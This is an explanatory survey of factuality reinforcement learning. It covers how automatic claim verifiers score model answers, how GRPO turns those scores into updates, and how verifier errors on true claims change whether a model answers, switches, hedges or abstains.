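# True claims that a fact checker contradicts or cannot confirm in factuality reinforcement learning

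## How claim checking becomes a training reward

Large language models mix true and false statements when they write about people, places and events. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Factuality reinforcement learning tries to reduce them. The model answers a question several times, an automatic checker scores each answer for accuracy, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

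The training algorithm has no direct access to the truth and receives only the judgment of a verifier, an automatic system that checks claims or answers during training. In factuality work, the verifier is usually another language model reading search results. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. A verifier can also withhold credit from a true claim or answer. How this affects the model depends on how a page of prose is turned into a reward and how the reward changes the model.

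### From a biography to one number

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) includes, as an example, one model's answer to the prompt "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England". The answer opens by stating that Mary was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553 until her death, and that she was the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon.

A language model first splits the answer into claims, single factual statements that the verifier can check separately. Those two sentences might yield seven claims: Mary was Queen of England; she was Queen of Ireland; her reign began in July 1553; it lasted until her death; Henry VIII was her father; Catherine of Aragon was her mother; Catherine was Henry's first wife. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined, sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information,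 and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

Software then looks for evidence on each claim, typically by sending the claim's text to a search engine and keeping the top results. The verifier compares the claim with that evidence and returns a verdict of supported if the evidence backs the claim, contradicted if it conflicts with the claim, or unverifiable if it does not settle the matter. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

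FActScore established the approach in 2023. It checks biographies against Wikipedia and scores them by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead and adds steps that rewrite vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. VeriScore, introduced by Song, Kim and Iyyer in *VERISCORE* (2024), extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, so advice, opinions and fiction no longer count against a response. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still reports VeriScore results, with GPT-5 as the judge.

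Min and colleagues define such a score by whether a given knowledge source supports a claim, and they set aside whether the claim is universally true. In their own data, for example, annotators marked as unsupported a statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms the statement, but its page on Arbore does not mention it.

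The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims $S$ divided by the number of claims $N$, but a response can score a perfect 1 by making one safe claim. VeriScore therefore takes the harmonic mean of precision and a stand-in for completeness, $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is a typical number of facts for that kind of question. If the Mary biography makes 20 claims, the verifier supports 17 and $K$ is 25, then precision is 0.85, completeness is 0.68 and the score is about 0.76.

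These scores began as ways to grade finished models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use one as a live reward, computed on each response the model writes during training. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, their reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

The first term is precision (the extra 1 avoids division by zero) and the second rewards detail. The third is a bonus given when another language model judges the response better than one from the model before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added this bonus after an early model, asked who Leon Wildes is, answered that he is an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. The original VeriScore code took about two minutes to check a response, and they cut this to under five seconds by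 running the steps in parallel.

In this formula, a single verdict changes the reward only a little. For the 20-claim biography, going from 17 supported claims to 16 lowers the precision term from 0.81 to 0.76 and slightly reduces the detail term. A single verdict matters more in other designs. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the verifier compares the entire response, rather than separate claims, with the retrieved documents. It returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so one mistaken contradiction reduces the biography's reward to 0.

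### From the number to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The reward $r(x, y)$ is the number from the previous step. Training adjusts the weights to increase the policy's average reward.

Most of the work on this subject uses one algorithm for the adjustment, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses from the current model, scores them all, and gives each one an advantage:

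$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A response with an above-average reward has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, while one with a below-average reward becomes less likely. Some versions, including the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use, don't divide by the standard deviation. Either way, the advantage depends on how the response's reward compares with those of the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

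Suppose the model answers the question "In what year did Mary I become queen?" eight times. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses the reward scheme in the table for short questions, giving 1 for an answer the verifier accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

| Eight sampled answers | Rewards | Mean | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight say 1553, verifier accepts | all 1 | 1 | all 0 |
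| Eight say 1553, verifier rejects | all 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| Seven say 1553, verifier rejects; one says "I don't know" | seven 0, one 0.5 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 for each 1553; +0.4375 for "I don't know" |

In the top two rows, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and so is the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm would move the weights. The update therefore doesn't push the model away from the correct answer in the second row, even though the verifier rejected it eight times. A rejection pushes the model away from an answer only when another response in the same group received a higher reward. This happens in the third row, where the update shifts the model from the true answer toward "I don't know".

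Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap in the third row. The single "I don't know" then has an advantage of 2.65, and each correct answer has an advantage of −0.38. These values are the same whether the reward for declining is 0.5 or 0.05, because the division cancels out the reward's size.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much a group teaches when every reward is 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ responses earn a 1, the update equals a direction (toward the rewarded responses and away from the others) multiplied by

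$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight responses, this is zero at $k = 0$ and $k = 8$, about 0.33 when one response differs from the other seven, and 0.5 at an even split. If each response has probability $p$ of earning the reward, the chance of a unanimous group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, or 66% for $p = 0.95$ and $G = 8$. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples other prompts to replace them.

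Long answers rarely receive equal rewards. Eight biographies of Mary I will contain different numbers of claims and earn eight different rewards, so nearly every group provides a training signal. But GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it for rewards on whole responses, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the update doesn't identify which of the 20 claims lowered the biography's reward. If all eight biographies include the same true claim and the verifier rejects it each time, the penalty is nearly the same for all of them and mostly cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The rejection affects training mainly when some of the eight leave the claim out.

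The same arithmetic limits what a reward can teach. The update is a sum over the responses in the group, so a response that was never sampled adds nothing to it, however high its reward would have been. A model that says "I don't know" to a question once in a hundred tries will do so in about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, the half-point reward for that answer has no effect. Training can still make an unsampled response more likely indirectly. Lowering the probability of one answer leaves more for the others, and because the model uses the same weights for every question, a habit reinforced on some questions can spread to others where it was rare. Still, the evidence suggests that training mostly selects among behaviors the model already has. Yue and Vance reach that conclusion for short factual questions, and *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026)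 finds for mathematics and instruction following that training mainly reorders ways of starting a response that the model already had. It also finds that training on one goal can make the behavior needed for a later goal too rare to sample.

One more term shapes the outcome, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The trainer keeps a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The full objective is to maximize

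$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

and its exact solution, a standard result, is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. So two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds, and a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Real training runs stop well short of this ideal, but it shows what $\beta$ does: the smaller it is, the more a given difference in reward can move the model. The values in use differ enormously. Yue and Vance set it at 0.2, *DeepSeekMath* at 0.04, and Chen, Asai and colleagues at 0.001 for the larger of their two models. (Implementations scale the reward differently, so the comparison is rough.)

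### What the model knew beforehand

Rejecting a true claim matters mainly when the claim came from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can recall from its weights without being shown a document. Little is lost if the verifier rejects a lucky guess. It is hard to tell whether a model has a particular piece of parametric knowledge, because the same model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

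The usual remedy is to ask the model each question many times before training starts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, use ten prompts per question, each with different worked examples. For each prompt, they record the model's top-choice answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness. A fact is HighlyKnown if the top choice is right under all ten prompts (their model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind) and MaybeKnown if it is right under only some. A fact is WeaklyKnown if the right answer appears only among the random samples, and Unknown if it never appears. These four groups made up 24%, 23%, 17% and 36% of their questions, respectively. Researchers still use this test, though sometimes with only the HighlyKnown and Unknown groups, as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How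 to Fix It* (2026) does.

Yue and Vance draw 32 samples per question from the untrained model. They also use agreement among the samples to measure confidence, which needs no answer key, but agreement alone is a poor substitute for knowledge. Their models made some confident errors, in which at least 20 of the 32 samples gave the same wrong answer. Confident right answers were six times as common, so a test based only on agreement would mistake an error for knowledge in about one of every seven confident answers.

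Sampling can also miss facts that a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations to score candidate answers. In 9% of roughly 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This has a limited effect on a study of rewards, because GRPO also cannot reinforce or discourage an answer that the model never produces. But "unknown" in these experiments often means "not recalled". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly found that, among 13 models, the strongest had encoded more than 95% of the Wikipedia facts in its benchmark, and that the main bottleneck was recalling them. Better models will therefore more often have stored the true claims that a checker wrongly rejects.

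These categories correspond to patterns in the groups of eight responses. If the model states a fact every time, all eight responses agree, and a mistaken verdict has no effect until a different response appears and earns a higher reward. If the model recalls the fact only some of the time, the group contains both true and false answers, and the verifier's judgment determines which become more likely. Gupta and Joshi conclude that wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly removes learning signal and does not reward wrong behavior. Most of the studies behind that conclusion are about mathematics, where a model usually earns nothing for declining to answer. Factual questions give the model more alternatives. It can say it doesn't know, make the statement vaguer, leave it out of a longer answer, or assert something false that the verifier happens to support. What does a model learn when the verifier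 does not credit its true answer?

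## Two ways a true claim can fail a check

A verifier can withhold credit from a true claim in two ways. It can judge the claim false (a contradicted true claim) or find the evidence inconclusive (an unverifiable true claim). Because a claim is either true or false and can receive any of the three verdicts, there are six possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: contradicted | Verdict: unverifiable |
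|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Correct credit | Contradicted true claim | Unverifiable true claim |
| The claim is false | False acceptance | Error caught | Error left open |

Both definitions depend on the facts at the time the model answers and on the verifier's verdict. The documents matter only through their effect on that verdict. If a page plainly confirms a true claim but the verifier misreads the page as conflicting with it, the claim is still a contradicted true claim. The broader term "false rejection" covers both outcomes, as well as rejections of true claims by answer keys and judges that can only accept or reject.

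A contradiction usually comes with a different answer. If a model dates Mary I's accession to 1553 and a page gives 1554, there are two years to choose between. If no page gives a year, the claim is unconfirmed, but there is no alternative to consider and much less reason to doubt 1553.

### Where mistaken contradictions come from

A verifier can contradict a true claim when its document is out of date. VitaminC, one of three fact-checking datasets that *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) studies, pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. Annotators wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. One claim is that the band Westlife made over 23.5 million sales in the UK, and the sentence that supports it gives a total of more than 24 million. A verifier with a copy of the page from an earlier year, when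 the total was lower, could contradict that claim.

Sources also contain errors. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 718 claims from expert-curated databases in biology, physics and astronomy. One is that niobium-86, a radioactive nucleus, has an isomeric state (a long-lived excited state) with a half-life of about 56.3 seconds. Its label is "refute" because later work showed that the state physicists had reported doesn't exist. A published paper could therefore contradict a model that correctly denies the state.

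A check can also go wrong when two things have similar names. In their guidelines for human curators, Ai and colleagues warn that similar protein names, such as CDK2 and CK2, are a major source of error in databases assembled by text mining. Identical names are even harder to handle. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from a sample of them against Wikipedia and selected websites. Their software merges the German city of Dresden with a town in Maine if both appear simply as "Dresden", and it looks for evidence by subject name alone. A true statement about the Maine town's population could therefore be compared with the German city's figures.

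The verifier can also label a claim as contradicted when the evidence doesn't contradict it. Saeed and Razniewski asked a human annotator to review 99 of their judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other websites. In the Wikipedia sample, the annotator agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. In the web sample, the annotator agreed with 70% of the "refuted" verdicts. Disagreements were usually about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or merely didn't mention it. These percentages are rough because the samples are small and the totals reported for the annotator's own labels don't quite match them.

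### Why evidence is missing

According to Atanasova and colleagues, evidence may be unavailable because knowledge sources are incomplete or because a claim is too new for anyone to have documented it. Wikipedia, for example, had pages on only 567 of 1,000 subjects randomly sampled from the LLMpedia articles. The selected websites provided usable evidence on 311 of the other 433.

Sometimes the document exists but the verifier never reads it. The LLMpedia software tries up to three web pages per subject and rejects pages that are paywalled, behind a CAPTCHA or shorter than 200 characters. Chen, Asai and colleagues save time by gathering evidence before training. For each prompt, they search the web using a reference response and store up to ten pages. During training, the verifier receives only the eight passages from these pages that best match the model's response. A true detail missing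 from the reference response may have no matching page among those stored.

They also discard any prompt with fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence is often too weak to check claims reliably. This should reduce the number of unverifiable claims in training. But it also removes some of the obscure subjects on which such claims are most common, so the model gets less practice on those subjects.

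A fact checker may return a definite verdict even when it lacks the evidence to settle a claim. Atanasova and colleagues deleted words, phrases or sentences from the evidence for a claim, asked people whether the remainder still settled it, and tested whether fact-checking models could detect when it didn't. The models detected insufficient evidence 63% of the time when part of a date was missing, but only 21% of the time when an adverbial phrase was missing. In the other cases, they returned a definite verdict that the evidence no longer justified. These were small classifiers that predate current language models, so the rates are probably out of date, but the human review of LLMpedia's verdicts found a similar error in a much newer judge.

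### How labelling rules treat silence

Whether silence counts against a claim is a choice that researchers write into the verifier's instructions, and they have chosen differently.

In their paper on Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), Chen, Asai and colleagues give a prompt for checking single claims and curating data that sorts claims into three categories. A claim is supported if the search results back every part of it and conflict with none. It is contradicted if some result conflicts with part of it and no result backs that part. It is inconclusive if the results leave part of it unchecked, if they disagree with one another about part of it, or if it mentions "Emily" or "the approach" without making clear which one. The reward uses a different prompt, for the whole response, under which information missing from the documents is not penalized.

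Saeed and Razniewski's prompt allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, never because the evidence omits it. The prompt includes worked examples. If the claim dates a school's founding to 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs, the verdict is "insufficient". Software then scans the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the refutations, so the judge still broke the rule occasionally.

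Ai and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. Their "refute" label covers claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which a thorough search finds no support. They reason, as in hypothesis testing, that a scientific claim should not be accepted until evidence supports it. The label means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, which is weaker than saying that the claim is false. They reserve "uncertain" for claims with relevant evidence that is partial or conflicting.

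The verdict then depends heavily on how thorough the search is. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 biology claims using one expert-chosen abstract for each, its verdicts matched the databases' labels 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, they matched 52.2% of the time. The model refuted too many claims in both settings, because a shallow search often found no explicit support and the rule treated such claims as refuted. An agent that kept searching until it had enough evidence matched 80% of the labels on one of the two sets of claims and 78% on the other.

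Schemes with only two labels, such as FActScore's, can't record whether a claim was contradicted or only unconfirmed. HoVer, another dataset in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported".

| Scheme | Evidence conflicts with the claim | Search finds nothing relevant | Sources disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, HoVer | Not supported | Not supported | No separate label |
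| Chen, Asai and colleagues, claim prompt | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, reward prompt | 0 | 1 | No rule |
| Saeed and Razniewski | Refuted | Insufficient | No rule |
| Ai and colleagues | Refute | Refute, if the search was thorough | Uncertain |

### How often each verdict occurs

LLMpedia has the most detailed counts. In its largest run, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, starting from the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each new article to further subjects. Subjects tend to be more obscure the more links they are from Bush. The judge checked up to ten claims per article. All figures are percentages of claims, averaged over articles.

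| Articles by GPT-5-mini | Subjects with evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two links from the start, checked against Wikipedia | 184 | 84.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| Six links from the start, checked against Wikipedia | 102 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample, checked against Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Random sample, checked against selected websites | 779 | 56.5 | 0.7 | 42.8 |
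| Subjects absent from Wikipedia, checked against selected websites | 311 | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

In the random sample checked against Wikipedia, claims were unverifiable about 25 times as often as they were contradicted. The unverifiable share triples between two links and six, while the contradicted share barely changes from row to row. The increase is presumably because pages on obscure subjects cover less. Missing pages can't explain it, since every subject in the Wikipedia rows has a Wikipedia page.

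Saeed and Razniewski's figures don't establish their conclusion that the model asserts no more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the check just fails to confirm true claims about them. A check can find no evidence for or against an invented detail about a little-known engineer, just as it can for a true one. A very small test by Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, illustrates the problem. Kumar asked a model questions with false premises about an animated film, such as what color the car was when there was no car. A separate checker compared the model's claims with descriptions of the film's frames and caught 11 fabrications. It labelled only 4 as contradictions and the other 7 as neutral, meaning that the description neither supported them nor ruled them out.

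In the LLMpedia counts, the verifier contradicts 1.2% of all claims, so contradicted true claims can make up at most 1.2% of the total. Unverifiable true claims could make up anywhere from 0% to 30.5%. A weaker model would produce a different mix. Before training, 76% of the claims in biographies by Qwen3-8B, the larger model in the Binary RAR experiments, lacked support, but that measurement didn't separate contradicted claims from unverifiable ones.

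### Separating "absent" from "contradicted"

A judge's instructions may leave open whether missing support counts as an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. For a reference $R$ and a claim $c$, they write $R \models c$ if the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts the claim. Every contradicted claim also lacks support, but many claims that lack support aren't contradicted. This gives two tests of whether an answer $a$ contains a hallucination, where 1 means that it does:

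$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in a : R \not\models c\right]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in a : R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and untrue})\right]$$

The faithfulness test flags an answer if any claim in it goes beyond the reference. The factual-correctness test flags it only for a contradiction or a specific false claim. The tests give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks.

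Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator checked each answer for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference wasn't enough, and found 499 free of errors. Seven language models then judged the same answers, once with a prompt based on faithfulness and once with one that separates absence from contradiction. The table shows the combined results for three of these judges.

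| Judge | Correct answers flagged (of 499), faithfulness prompt | Correct answers flagged, correctness prompt | False answers missed (of 401), faithfulness prompt | False answers missed, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers with the faithfulness prompt and 15% with the other prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's rate changed much less, apparently because it already applied the more lenient interpretation of the faithfulness prompt. Using a strong judge therefore doesn't prevent the problem if its instructions are ambiguous.

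Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, giving the faithfulness prompt the correctness prompt's more detailed structure did not detectably improve it, and shortening the correctness prompt did not make it worse, so the difference came from the criterion. In the second, removing the extra details from answers lowered the share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions account for more than half of these false rejections, but not all.

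However, all three judges in the table missed more false answers when claims missing from the reference no longer counted as errors. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B, a much weaker judge, missed 117 of one model's 153 false answers. These results come from short questions, whose references are a few words long and omit almost everything, and nobody used the labels to train a model. A verifier with web search would less often find nothing about a claim, but it would still need a rule for whether to count such claims as errors.

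### Cases near the boundary

A checker can refute a whole claim when only part of it is false. FEVER, the third dataset in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, includes the claim that Sindh borders Indian states and is in India. Sindh does border Indian states, but it is a province of Pakistan, so FEVER labels the whole claim refuted. The three-way prompt of Chen, Asai and colleagues would also label it contradicted, since nothing supports the part about being in India. LLMpedia's prompt labels partly correct but overstated claims "refuted" and adds a tag for the type of error. In the scheme of Ai and colleagues, the claim could be "refute" or "uncertain", because the evidence contradicts part of it and supports part of it. It is better to split the claim before checking it, so that the true statement about borders gets its own verdict.

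Splitting doesn't help when sources disagree about a single fact. Suppose seven passages date Mary I's accession to 1553 and one badly edited page gives 1554. Under the three-way prompt, the true date is inconclusive. The prompt behind the Binary RAR reward has no rule for conflicting documents, so the one bad page could make the same claim count as contradicted, for a reward of 0.

When a list leaves someone out, its wording determines whether the omission contradicts a claim or only fails to confirm it. Zamfir Arbore did work for the newspaper *Românul*, but suppose that a page on the newspaper named several of its staff and left him out. If the list began with "the staff included", the omission would neither confirm nor contradict the claim that he worked there. If it began with "the entire staff consisted of", the omission would contradict the claim, even though the page never mentions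 Arbore. A judge that follows LLMpedia's prompt could find the claim contradicted in the second case, because a complete list is a positive statement that excludes him, or "insufficient", because the prompt gives that label to anything the evidence doesn't mention.

The correct label depends on whether the list is complete. Ai and colleagues' rule for searches that find no evidence depends on a similar assumption, that the scientific literature is a nearly complete list of the established facts in its field. That may be reasonable for interactions between well-studied proteins, but it would be a poor assumption about the early career of a minor journalist.

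A rejection can also come from a verifier that thinks the answer is right. The judges in the main experiments by Yue and Vance read no documents. Each one estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and the answer passes if this exceeds a cut. At a cut of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and models trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tried a cut at which the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which meant accepting only those it rated above 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so the answer failed and earned the same 0 as a wrong one. (Models trained with cuts this strict stopped answering whole categories of question.)

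This false rejection is closer to "unverifiable" than to "contradicted", since the judge considered the answer almost certainly true, although no search took place. Rejections by answer keys are just as hard to classify. On NQ-open, a collection of short factual questions, the key used by Yue and Vance rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit found correct. The key accepts only text that matches its short reference answers, so it rejects a correct answer that is worded differently without anyone having checked it against evidence.

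### How far a verdict should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each verdict should raise or lower confidence in a claim:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid v)}{P(\text{false} \mid v)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(v \mid \text{true})}{P(v \mid \text{false})}$$

Here $v$ is the verdict. For illustration, suppose that a model assigns a claim a 95% probability of being true, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that the verifier returns each verdict at the rates in the table. The rates for true claims resemble LLMpedia's overall shares, and those for false claims are invented.

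| Verdict | Rate for true claims | Rate for false claims | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.68 | 0.10 | 6.8 | 99% |
| Unverifiable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 92% |
| Contradicted | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 49% |

The probability that the claim is true and contradicted is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the probability that it is false and contradicted is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020. If the checker contradicts the claim, the chance that it is true is therefore 0.019 / 0.039, or about 49%. If the checker neither confirms nor contradicts it, the odds that it is true fall only from 19:1 to 11.4:1, which leaves the model 92% sure.

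With these rates, a contradiction should make the model think the claim is more likely false than true, unless it was more than about 95% sure beforehand. A model that was 80% sure should drop to 17%, and it would be sensible to defer to the verifier. A model that was 99% sure should still be 83% sure, and would usually do better to keep its answer. Even if a contradiction leaves the model 49% sure, switching to a rival answer makes sense only if the evidence favors that particular answer, because the remaining 51% may be spread over several.

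The conclusion also depends on how the verifier performs on the kind of claim being checked. If it often confuses two people with the same name and contradicts 20% of true claims about them, a contradiction should lower belief only to 90%. Finding nothing can also be strong evidence against a claim, if a true claim would almost certainly have left a record. If only 5% of true claims in some field are unverifiable, against 50% of false ones, an unverifiable result should lower belief from 95% to 66%. This is the strongest argument for counting a thorough but fruitless search against a claim. Repeating a check adds little, because a verifier that reads the same outdated page on every pass through the training data still has only one piece of evidence.

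A model in training can't reason this way, because its reward is only a number, without the verifier's verdict or any document or rival answer. If the reward credits only supported claims, contradicted and unverifiable claims get the same reward. Someone who was 95% sure of a claim and learned only that it had received no credit should become 87% sure. That drop is too large if the verifier couldn't confirm the claim and far too small if it contradicted the claim.

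When a response makes a single claim, a reward that penalizes only contradictions shows whether the verifier contradicted that claim. When a longer response gets a single reward of 0 or 1, the verifier's mistakes accumulate across its claims. If the verifier mistakenly contradicts 2% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a biography with 20 true claims has a 33% chance of at least one mistaken contradiction.

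## What the model earns for answering, switching, hedging or abstaining

In the earlier example, the model is asked when Mary I became queen. It can give the true year, 1553, switch to a rival answer such as 1554, hedge with "sometime in the 1550s", or abstain with "I don't know". Training makes a reply more likely when it earns more reward than the other replies in its group, so which of the four become more likely depends on what each earns.

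That depends on what the verifier finds. In the contradicted case below, it reads a badly edited page that gives 1554, so it judges the true date false and supports the rival date. In the unverifiable case, no page gives a year, so it can't confirm or refute either date.

### Payoffs for the four replies

A support-required reward credits only supported claims. The version used here gives 1 for a supported answer, 0 for any other answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", as Yue and Vance do. A contradiction-only reward gives 0 for a contradicted answer and 1 for everything else, including "I don't know", which makes no claim to contradict.

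*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an incorrect answer. Its grader compares short answers with a reference answer and has no "unverifiable" verdict, so any answer the reference doesn't support counts as incorrect.

| Reply | Support-required: truth contradicted | Support-required: truth unverifiable | Contradiction-only: truth contradicted | Contradiction-only: truth unverifiable | Three-level: truth contradicted | Three-level: truth unverifiable |
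|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer (1553) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rival answer (1554) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hedge ("the 1550s") | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the hedge row are the least certain. They assume that the two rewards requiring support use a strict verifier that accepts only a specific year. A more lenient verifier could accept a page giving 1554 as support for "the 1550s" and give the hedge the full reward. A three-level grader could also treat the hedge as an admission of uncertainty and give it 0.

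All three rewards can rank a false answer above the true one when the verifier contradicts the truth, but none of them does when the verifier finds nothing. Without evidence, the verifier can't distinguish a true answer from an invented one, so 1553, 1554 and a wild guess of 1561 all earn the same reward, and training favors neither true nor false answers.

The damage from a contradiction depends on whether the model ever gives the answer the verifier supports. If the model's only other answer is 1558, the page giving 1554 contradicts that too. Under the support-required reward, each reply then scores the same as in the unverifiable case, and only "I don't know" scores higher than the true answer.

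The three-level reward is a rescaled version of the support-required one, since doubling 1, 0.5 and 0 and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1. The two produce the same advantages when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Wei and colleagues explain their reward by sorting groups of responses into categories. A group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions makes abstaining more likely, and one that contains an abstention and at least one correct answer usually makes it less likely. A false rejection can move a group from one category to the other, as in the earlier example of seven rejected true answers and one "I don't know".

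### When "I don't know" pays more than an answer

Let $q$ be the chance that the verifier accepts an answer. If the reward is $A$ for an accepted answer, $B$ for a rejected one and $u$ for "I don't know", answering pays more on average when

$$qA + (1-q)B > u, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{u-B}{A-B}$$

When rejected answers earn 0, abstaining earns more on average than answering if the chance of acceptance times the reward for an accepted answer is less than the reward for "I don't know". The threshold chance of acceptance is 0.5 for both Yue and Vance's reward and TruthRL's.

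Other researchers adjust the threshold. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an error, which makes the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) calls this a common formulation. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fix the reward for an error at −1 and vary the reward for abstaining. For short questions, Chen, Asai and colleagues give the same reward, 1, for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer.

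| Scheme | Accepted | Rejected | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, λ = 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 67% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, λ = 5 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 83% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, λ = 20 | 1 | −20 | 0 | 95% |
| Jha and colleagues, abstention payoff −0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
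| Jha and colleagues, abstention payoff 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

In the last row, an answer can at best tie with "I don't know", so the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer. To keep the model answering, Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they report that accuracy holds up when this penalty is moderate.

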